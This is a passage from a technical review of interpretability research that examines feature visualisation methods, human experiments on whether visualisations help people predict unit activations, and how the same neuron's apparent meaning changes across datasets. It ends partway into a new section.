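Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the older method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert on three networks. For one of them, a ResNet, six other classifiers gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of MACO's images, against 20% to 64% for the older method. MACO improved much less on FID, which measures how far the statistics of a set of images are from those of real photographs (312.66 against 318.15, where lower is better). Görgün and colleagues later got far worse results from MACO with a ResNet-50, which gave the intended label to only 29.43% of the images synthesised for it. They used a different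 image size, so the method may be sensitive to its settings.

Fel and colleagues also found that more natural visualisations excited the target unit less. When they removed the random crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the target class's score rose from 5.12 to 11.7, but the FID worsened from 211.0 to 324.5.

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, abandons activation maximisation altogether. It looks for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs. Take one channel and sort its activations at all positions from lowest to highest. Let z₍ₖ₎ be the k-th activation in this list for the synthesised image, and r₍ₖ₎ the average k-th activation for the reference photographs. VITAL minimises

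L = Σ mean (z₍ₖ₎ − r₍ₖ₎)² + R(x)

The mean is over positions and channels, the sum is over several layers, and R(x) is a mild penalty for noise. If photographs of peppers excite a "shiny green skin" channel in only a few places, an image covered in green skin will have too many high activations and therefore a large loss. For a class output, the references are normally 50 random training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches of photographs that excite it most. In that case, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit.

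ResNet-50 labelled 99.90% of VITAL's images as intended. CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, recognised 66.62% of them, compared with 69.11% of real ImageNet photographs and 12.87% of MACO's images. People also rated VITAL's images as easier to understand. Results for an older method, DeepInversion, show why the second model is useful. ResNet-50 labelled all of DeepInversion's images as intended, but CLIP recognised only 29.90% of them.

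The most recent of these methods generates a whole distribution of images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from p(x), the probability of image x among natural images. They look for a new distribution q in which the unit's average activation reaches a chosen level and which otherwise stays as close to p as possible. The solution is

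q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β a(x))

where a higher β favours stronger activations. The logarithm of the right-hand side is β a(x) + log p(x), which has the same form as activation maximisation with a penalty for unnatural images. The difference is that the method, EnergyDPS, draws typical samples from q instead of searching for its peak. It uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates what the finished image will look like and shifts the current one in the direction that would increase the unit's activation.

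Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 learned features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, after tuning the competing methods to reach similar activations. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO scored 0.42. Four people also rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO.

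The main experiments for the three methods don't include the layer-by-layer check that Geirhos and colleagues recommend for every new visualisation method. Fel and colleagues come closest, by measuring the distance between visualisations and photographs of the same class in a network's intermediate layers. MACO lowers that distance from 1,837 to 1,248 on the ResNet, but without a figure for unrelated photographs we can't tell whether 1,248 is small or large. Görgün and colleagues plotted activations in the penultimate layer, where VITAL's images of five dog breeds fell among photographs of the right breeds. In Inception-V1, however, the worst mismatch was in much earlier layers. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also judge their new diffusion-based method by changes in activation and by realism.

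VITAL might well score better on the check than older methods, but a good score would be weaker evidence that the network processes its visualisations as it processes real images. This is because VITAL's loss pulls the activations in several layers towards those of real photographs, and the check measures whether activations are similar to those of real photographs.

### What the reference data adds

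The contents of a photograph-like image can come from the network or from the photographs that shaped the search. The cow units show how hard these sources are to separate. The table gives the share of samples of each kind when the formula for q is applied to units A and B with β = 5. In the first case, p matches the training data, in which cows and grass nearly always appear together. In the second, grass is independent of cows under p.

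| Sample | A, training data | B, training data | A, grass independent | B, grass independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 96.2% | 96.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Cow, no grass | 3.1% | 0.1% | 37.3% | 0.7% |
| Grass, no cow | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 37.3% |
| Neither | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With the training data as the model of natural images, a set of four samples will consist entirely of cows on grass 86% of the time, whichever unit produced it. The samples are realistic and strongly excite the unit, but they don't show whether the classifier will work on a beach. When the model makes grass independent of cows, more than a third of A's samples are cows without grass, and more than a third of B's are grass without cows. The units are the same in both cases, but the correlation between cows and grass in the training data hid the difference between them.

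VITAL can depend even more heavily on its references. In its basic version for class outputs, the loss compares activations in earlier layers with those of photographs from the class, and does not include the class output. If A and B were two outputs on top of the same earlier layers, and the reference photographs all showed cows on grass, VITAL would draw the same cow on grass for both, even if A and B had different peaks.

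Relevance weights make the calculation depend on the output again. When Görgün and colleagues applied them to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the visualisation then showed mainly the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe a trade-off between a whole mushroom, which people find easier to interpret, and an image more faithful to the network's reasoning.

They also varied the reference photographs while leaving the ResNet-50 unchanged. In one test they took the references from ImageNet's test set instead of its training set. In others they contaminated the references with 5, 10 or 20 photographs from other classes.

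| Reference photographs | Labelled as intended by ResNet-50 | FID (lower is better) | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% |
| Test set | 99.27% | 65.93 | 61.63% |
| 5 from other classes | 99.97% | 72.73 | 61.03% |
| 10 from other classes | 99.83% | 86.73 | 56.20% |
| 20 from other classes | 99.93% | 113.30 | 47.30% |

Görgün and colleagues take these results as a sign of robustness, since even the contaminated sets produced better images than earlier methods. But the images changed considerably while the network stayed the same, and ResNet-50 classified images from the most contaminated set as accurately as those from the clean one. A user who checked only that the network recognised its own visualisation would therefore miss the contamination.

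The test-set result is some evidence against overfitting to particular photographs, but it is little help in ruling out spurious cues, since cows probably stand on grass in both sets. VITAL also worked well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where CLIP recognised 78.30% of VITAL's images. None of these tests kept the network and the class fixed while changing the usual background, for example by replacing cows in fields with cows on beaches. When VITAL used random references that did not match the class, its images lost their coherence.

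The same concern applies to generators, such as the one that produced the whole bell pepper, and Bladon and Bent avoided them for this reason. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model of natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that affect the network. Fel and colleagues similarly say of MACO that a visualisation may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, and that this would worsen its realism scores.

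A classifier can also respond differently to a photograph and a realistic generated image with much the same content. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) paired 793 photographs of scenes with images generated by diffusion models, which had the same kind of scene and the same listed objects. It then compared activations in the last hidden layer of a classifier. For neurons associated with an object in the scene, the photograph produced the higher activation in 65.7% of comparisons when the generator had only a text description, and in 74.0% when it also had the photograph. The paper reports larger differences, above 90%, for neurons that the photograph had strongly activated, but some drop would be likely with any second image, because these neurons were chosen for their strong response to the first. The study covered only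 one layer, and the generated scenes were not feature visualisations.

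## Do visualisations help people predict how a network responds?

A visualisation may help people predict how a unit responds to photographs even if the network processes visualisations and photographs quite differently. Several research groups have tested this by showing people images that illustrate what activates a unit, then asking which of two new pictures activates it more. This is a better test than asking whether a visualisation looks clear, because people's answers can be checked against the unit's actual activations.

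### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such experiment on hidden units. It used Inception-V1 and the visualisation method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. In some trials, participants saw nine reference images synthesised to activate a channel as strongly as possible and nine synthesised to activate it as weakly as possible. Between them were two ImageNet photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. Participants picked the photograph they thought activated the channel more and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Other trials used photographs with extreme activations as the reference images, or had no reference images.

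Ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthesised images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (the margins are two standard errors). With no reference images they were close to 50%, which is chance. Suppose that a person knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

so 82% corresponds to knowing the answer 64% of the time, and 92% to knowing it 84% of the time. Visualisations do tell people something about how channels respond to photographs, but other photographs tell them more.

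A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, found a wider gap, with accuracy of 72 ± 4% for synthesised images and 91 ± 3% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as readers of papers often do, accuracy was about 65% with a synthesised image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than novices. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were at most slightly easier than random ones, so hand-picking seems a smaller problem than critics feared.

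Participants were also less confident, on average, with visualisations, which were less informative than photographs. When they answered correctly, they were "very confident" much more often with photographs and responded about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues also asked how intuitive the visualisations seemed as explanations of photographs, on a scale from −100 to +100. The average was near zero and opinions varied widely, even though all three channels in this part came from a selection of interpretable ones. A few participants called the synthesised images exhausting.

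Borowski and colleagues made the task easy because they wanted to measure the best performance that people could achieve. For the cow units A and B, the two photographs would show a cow on grass and a scene with neither a cow nor grass. Anyone who had seen the visualisation of a cow on grass would choose correctly every time for both units, even without knowing which unit they were judging. A perfect score would therefore not show whether people could predict how either unit responds to a cow on a beach.

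### Predicting which part of a photograph matters

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that synthesis separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely accompany them. If people can learn these causes from a visualisation, they should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on 18 channels of the same network.

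The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, covering a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. The experiment involved 323 crowd workers and more than 12,000 trials. For each of five conditions, the analysis used 50 workers who had passed all the attention checks.

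| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

By the formula above, the visualisations raised the share of known answers from 20% to about 35%. Photographs raised it just as much, so the experiment does not support the idea that synthesised images are especially good at revealing causes.

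People scored 60% without any information about the channel because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. Zimmermann and colleagues tested several rules that ignore the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area. People who saw the visualisations scored only four or five points higher than these rules.

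Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, took the test and did only 1 to 6% better than the crowd workers. Participants agreed with one another only moderately, and those who saw synthesised images were relatively inconsistent.

Unlike the first task, this one could in principle distinguish the cow units. Covering the cow in a picture of a cow on grass lowers A's activation from 1.0 to 0.1 but B's only to 0.9. The rule "the main object matters" is right for A but wrong for B, and a visualisation of a cow on grass gives people no reason to abandon it. People looking for spurious cues most need help when this rule fails, and average accuracy does not show whether visualisations help in those cases.

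The squares all had the same size and shape, so they may often have covered only part of the relevant feature or extended beyond it. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation.

### More networks and less extreme photographs

These early results came from a single network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than visualisations for all seven networks on which the researchers tested both. The other two were vision transformers, a newer design, for which they found no satisfactory visualisation method. Extra training against adversarial examples made a ResNet-50's visualisations more useful, but still less useful than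 photographs. People did not find more accurate classifiers easier to interpret.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These still activate the unit more than about 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell close to chance with visualisations as references, and also dropped sharply with photographs as references. This is expected from the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues, which show that knowing a function's extremes reveals little about its other values.

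This test may have been unfair, because a unit might respond to one feature at its peak and to another at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues think this is unlikely, since the activations taper off smoothly with no second peak. But activations can taper off smoothly even when a unit responds to two features. Oikarinen and Weng's channel for snow and skiing also responded, more weakly, to dog-like animals. Either way, someone who relied on the visualisation would mispredict the unit's response to many ordinary photographs.

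The same study has the most direct evidence on confidence. People were less confident overall with visualisations, as in the first experiment. When the references were photographs, high-confidence answers were correct more often than low-confidence ones for almost all the networks, but when the references were visualisations, this was true for two networks at most. This is a serious problem for someone auditing a classifier, because they are most likely to act on the visualisations that seem clear.

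### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Participants in these tests may get some answers right without any idea of what the unit detects. If all the weakly activating references show corn, a participant can reject the query photograph of corn and choose the other one. A few participants in the first study said they had used this kind of elimination.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the weakly activating photographs help on their own. They kept those photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking (around 25,000 out of 50,000), which give almost no information about the unit. Guessing would have produced a score of 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The ResNet had looked easier to interpret in the 2023 study (83% against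 80%), but subtracting these baselines puts the vision transformer ahead. The control used photographs, so the size of the effect with synthesised images is unknown.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that did not ask participants to choose between two answers. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The features came from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Participants saw a MACO visualisation together with nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps of the active areas, so the results do not isolate the effect of the visualisation.

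The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. ViT-B and ViT-S learned from labelled images, while the other four are general-purpose models.

| Network | Clicking score (50 is chance) | Agreement between descriptions (higher is better) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
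| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People seem to have felt about equally confident whether or not they understood a network's features. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on both measures of understanding in the table, but the differences in confidence are small and there are only six networks, so the results don't show that confidence rises as understanding falls. Colin and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how well people understood a network's features and how well the network performed on three standard tasks. They warn that a model whose features seem interpretable may still fail under distribution shift.

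### Clearer visualisations

The visualisations in the early experiments were hard to read, and newer ones might do better. Görgün and colleagues ran two studies of VITAL, their method for making visualisations whose activations match those of real photographs. In the first, 58 volunteers rated how well visualisations of class outputs fitted the class name and how well visualisations of hidden units fitted photographs that activate those units. The volunteers also described some class visualisations without knowing the class. VITAL did best in all three parts, and descriptions of its images were much closer in meaning to the correct class names than descriptions of other methods' images.

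This study tested whether people could recognise what a visualisation shows, not whether they could predict the network's response to a new picture. Correctly naming an espresso in a visualisation shows only that the image looks like espresso. The ratings for hidden units also somewhat favour VITAL, because it fits its images to the activations of the same kind of photographs that the volunteers used to judge the result.

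The second study had 42 participants and followed the protocol of the earlier prediction experiments. It covered four class outputs and nine hidden units of a ResNet-50, and measured confidence on a scale up to 3.

| Method | Class outputs: correct | Class outputs: confidence | Hidden units: correct | Hidden units: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | not applicable | not applicable |
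| MACO | 92.9% | 2.51 | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert | 90.5% | 2.45 | 87.3% | 2.05 |

Here the methods with higher accuracy also produced higher confidence, which is reassuring. However, VITAL's images made people more confident than DeepInversion's, with no difference in accuracy. This may be because accuracy could not exceed 100%, but more realistic images could also raise confidence without improving predictions.

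The percentages for hidden units are consistent with 126 answers per method, which would mean VITAL beat MACO by eight answers. Even the oldest method scored 87%, far above the 67 or 68% in the 2021 occlusion experiment, so these questions were probably easier. The results include no scores for people who saw only photographs or no references at all. VITAL may well be a better visualisation method, but it has not yet been shown to beat photographs, which outperformed earlier methods.

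### Replacing the participants

Experiments with people are expensive. The 2023 study estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would cost about 25,000 dollars, and the researchers released their data to help others build automatic measures. Colin and colleagues report that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel produced such a measure in 2024. It replaces the participant with a calculation of how similar the query and reference images look, and its scores correlate with human results. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used it to attribute most of the differences between networks to a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

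*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) replaced human participants with GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The model received an explanation of a sparse autoencoder feature and predicted which of two held-out images activated it more. The benchmark had 1,000 features with five pairs of images each. The images in each pair were similar overall but differed greatly in how much they activated the feature, which makes the test harder than choosing between a cow on grass and an unrelated scene.

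None of the explanations used activation maximisation. Some were written descriptions, and others were top-activating images, sometimes shown with low-activation images. The researchers also tried a new kind of evidence, in which they strengthened or weakened a feature in the network's representation of a photograph and used a decoder to convert the result back into a picture. In one example, the top-activating photographs showed birds with pale tails, which left it unclear whether the feature concerned colour, pose or flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that it concerned colour.

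For DINOv3 on a collection of North American birds, accuracy was 62.8% with a description, 66.3% with top-activating images, 73.0% with low-activation images added, and 74.8% with the altered pictures as well. Across four datasets and two networks, all results were between 59% and 77%. Adding the altered pictures to both kinds of image helped in seven of eight comparisons, usually by one or two points. The low-activation images produced the larger gain, though some of it may reflect elimination, as it did with people. Gu and colleagues also found that altering a single feature moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, so the pictures are not always reliable evidence about the feature. A model's score does not measure how well people would do with the same explanations, or how confident they would feel.

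### Activations on familiar images

All these prediction tests draw their query images from the familiar distribution. The main human experiments used ImageNet photographs, and the images that GPT-5.6-Terra judged were held out from the same datasets as the examples in its explanations. The tests also measure how well people or models predict the activation of one unit or feature, not a classifier's accuracy on shifted data. Someone could correctly predict every activation of a "grass" unit without knowing whether the classifier can recognise a cow without grass.

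The confidence ratings have a similar limitation. To measure overconfidence, one needs people to state a probability:

overconfidence = average stated probability of being right − share of answers that are right

A person who is 90% sure on average and right 67% of the time is overconfident by 23 percentage points. The ratings from 1 to 3 or 1 to 5 can't be compared with accuracy in this way. They can show whether confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, but not whether people are too confident overall. Unlike an auditor examining a classifier before its release, participants in the first experiment and the 2023 study also learned after each trial whether they had been right. Some in the first experiment said this feedback helped them find better strategies.

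Studies of other explanation methods give mixed evidence on trust. Borowski and colleagues cite one study in which faulty explanations did not reduce people's trust and another in which explanations did not increase their confidence. Both studies concerned explanations of individual decisions. None of the experiments described here directly measured false confidence about new data, because none asked people to look at visualisations, predict a classifier's accuracy on shifted data and say how sure they were.

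## Why does the same unit seem to mean different things on different datasets?

An interpretation of a unit can correctly predict its activations on one dataset but may fail on another, because top-activating examples can only show what a dataset contains. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, a language network from Google that can summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron and looked at the sentences that activated it most.

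The sentences that most activated neuron 221 had a different theme in each of three datasets, although the network was the same. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others, which made the neuron seem easy to interpret. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages, they described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

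To see whether this neuron was unusual, the researchers added a fourth dataset, 203,736 items from a random sample of Wikipedia, and set up a blind test. Annotators saw ten sentences at a time: the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a sum of all 768 activations with random weights) or ten random sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them. Two annotators judged whether each set had a pattern, which could be any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

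| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each, whereas a neuron with a single consistent meaning would have one. The samples are small, but they suggest that a random mixture of neurons shows a clear pattern as often as a single neuron does. If so, a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron has learned to detect something in particular, though people usually interpret it that way.

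### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

A sentence's 768 activations can serve as the coordinates of a point in space. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the four datasets occupy largely separate regions of this space, and that a linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. Sentences with similar content also tend to lie close together.

This invented example uses two coordinates instead of 768. Each row represents ten nearly identical sentences at almost the same point (h₁, h₂). One unit has the activation h₁ + h₂. The last column shows another direction, h₁ − h₂.

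| Sentences | Position | h₁ + h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora: meanings of songs | (5, 0.5) | **5.5** | 4.5 |
| Quora: relationship advice | (4, 0) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Quora: programming | (4.5, −2) | 2.5 | **6.5** |
| Wikipedia: dated events | (0.5, 5) | **5.5** | −4.5 |
| Wikipedia: animal species | (0, 4) | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Wikipedia: town populations | (−0.5, 3) | 2.5 | **−3.5** |

The unit's top ten sentences on Quora are all about songs, and its top ten on Wikipedia are all dated events. The two groups activate the unit equally but are 6.4 apart, while the questions about songs are only 1.1 from the questions about relationships. This is possible because the unit's activation depends only on how far a point lies in one direction. The other direction picks out programming questions and town populations, which look just as meaningful, because some cluster lies furthest along any direction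 and the sentences in a cluster resemble one another.

The researchers tested this explanation by comparing how similar each top sentence was to the other top sentences with how similar it was to its ten nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the two sets of similarities had an average overlap of 0.026 when annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 when they had not. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but both numbers are small, so closeness may be only part of the explanation.

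Unusual sentences and annotators who readily see patterns also contribute. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others supplied 48% of all top activations, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. But different datasets gave different patterns even after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences. The six annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

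### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe three ways in which a network might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere: from any starting point, moving that way leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset lies.
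- A local concept is just a cluster of similar sentences, and no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

In the invented example, adding (1, 1) to the position of the relationship questions gives a point close to the songs, but adding it to the position of the animal species gives a point close to the dated events. So songs are at most a dataset-level concept for this unit.

To look for global concepts in BERT, the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Five frequencies in random order would steadily rise or fall in 2/5! = 1.7% of cases. In a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four. Chance would almost never produce the same trend in all four datasets, so BERT does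 seem to have some global directions, but most of the regularities in one dataset do not carry over to the others.

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one network, mainly its last layer, and examined two earlier layers only informally. They suggested looking for similar illusions in images.

### One scene classifier, two sets of labels

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar problem in a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene. To interpret the trained network, they ran two sets of images through it, known as probe datasets. One had 19,733 images from ADE20k and the other had 10,103 from Pascal. Both datasets have labels for the objects in each image and their parts.

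One of their methods, Network Dissection, finds the places in the images where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then compares these places with the areas that people have labelled with each concept:

overlap = (area that is both active and labelled) / (area that is active, labelled or both)

The neuron receives the label with the highest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 0.04. 123 neurons received a label from both datasets. These are some of them, with the overlap in brackets.

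| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | bus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | television (0.086) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |

The paper's main text says that 60 of the 123 neurons received very different labels, but its supplement says 69. The supplement lists every pair of labels, and a count of the unrelated pairs comes close to 69, so 69 (56%) is probably correct. The exact number depends on judgements such as whether a car and a bus count as related.

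Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Using Pascal also made "dog" important for cornfields. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the contents of the datasets caused these differences. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible.

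A third method represents a concept as a direction in the network's activations. It trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images that contain, say, a ceiling from those of images that do not, and takes the classifier's weights as the concept vector v. The researchers compared the vectors from the two datasets using cosine similarity:

cos(v₁, v₂) = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean for 32 concepts was 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in a table, which is an angle of about 85 degrees. Each vector still detected its concept well on its own dataset.

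These low similarities are harder to interpret than the changed labels. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two groups of images, so even vectors from two halves of one dataset might differ considerably. Comparing vectors from two such halves would show how much of the difference comes from the change of dataset. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) also cites evidence that concept vectors vary with the layer and with the concept's position in the image.

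The researchers also measured how well a probe dataset could explain the classifier at best. They kept the network's features, reset its last layer and retrained that layer to reproduce the original predictions on the probe images. The copy matched 75.7% of predictions with ADE20k and only 63.7% with Pascal. For a bird classifier, with probe images similar to its training data, the copy matched 89.3%.

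### How people used the explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people. They showed photographs to 125 crowd workers and asked which of four scene classes the network had chosen for each one. Some workers marked the concepts they could see from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and a formula turned their marks into a score for each class. Others saw ten example images for each class instead.

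| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25%. For the concept lists, the last column shows how often the class with the highest score was the network's choice. The study used only photographs for which marking every concept correctly would have led to the right class, so the errors came from people missing concepts or marking ones that were absent. The concept lists did slightly better than example images, but the difference is small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points). The photographs were also chosen to suit the explanations, so people would probably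 do worse with an explanation from a different dataset.

The explanations are also doubtful because many of the concepts are harder for a classifier to learn than the scenes they are supposed to explain. The explanation for "bathroom", for example, used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The network may therefore not recognise a bathroom by first recognising these objects.

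### Units that respond to several things

Perhaps neuron 239 really does respond to both pool tables and horses, and each dataset reveals one half of its behaviour. There are good theoretical reasons to expect such units. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In the standard model, a layer's activations are a sum

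h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so a unit that measures one feature also picks up others. For example, a unit might have the activation

a = (pool table) + 0.6 × (horse)

A unit that responds to both horses and pool tables would look like a pure detector of pool tables on a dataset without horses, and like a detector of horses on a dataset without pool tables. Shi and colleagues point out that a unit can also respond to several features when their directions are perpendicular, if those directions do not line up with individual neurons.

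Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this explanation by checking whether each of the 69 neurons had an overlap above 0.04 for both of its labels. They found that only 7 did, and concluded that neurons with several meanings are not the cause.

But this test may miss many such neurons, because the overlap depends on how common a concept is. Suppose a neuron is highly active in 1,000 patches of a dataset, including every patch that shows a horse. If there are 200 horse patches, the overlap for "horse" is 200/1,000 = 0.2. If there are only 20, it is 0.02, which is below the threshold, even though the neuron responds to every horse. The frequency of dogs differs by more than a factor of ten between the two datasets. A low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a neuron does not respond to something rare.

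Some units in image classifiers have several roles. The channel for snow and skiing that Oikarinen and Weng found also responds to dog-like animals, and on a dataset without snow its top images might well be dogs. They also describe a neuron that responds to different types of birds at different levels of activation.

A unit can be mislabelled when the thing it responds to often appears with something else in the dataset. In an example from *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a neuron that responds to cartons may get the label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. Showing the labelling model similar images that do not activate the neuron can help correct this.

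To look for several meanings in one unit, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning and has a language model describe each cluster. One neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL, previously labelled "possibly monosemantic" (having a single meaning), responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. The best of a unit's five descriptions separated matching texts from others with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. But clusters of random sentences still scored 0.68, so some of the apparent success comes from having five attempts. The method also draws all its texts from one collection, so it can't find a meaning that never appears there.

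### Testing a fixed label on new data

A stricter test keeps the label fixed and changes the data. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) applies this test to sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model. Other language models had labelled the features from the texts that activated them most. Karne used 300 sentences in Serbian, which can be written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet without changing the wording or meaning.

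Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes". In a late layer, these features did not activate on 7.3% of reworded English sentences, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in the Latin alphabet and 34.6% in Cyrillic. The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to the selection, which favoured features that worked in English, but the gap between the two alphabets is not, because neither Serbian version was used in the selection. The labels were largely accurate for the top examples, but did not indicate that the features would be less reliable on Serbian.

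Other studies of language models are more encouraging. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) kept labels fixed and found that they described features about equally well on three very different datasets. However, it sampled only features active in more than 10% of the dataset, and rarer features may not transfer as well. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, found that features learned purely from text also worked on images, but calls this observation very preliminary.

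*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that many features were less active on a second collection of texts, but that the active ones were about as interpretable as before. This is weaker evidence of a stable meaning, because neuron 221 was easy to interpret on every dataset but had a different interpretation on each.

### Averages that hide part of the data

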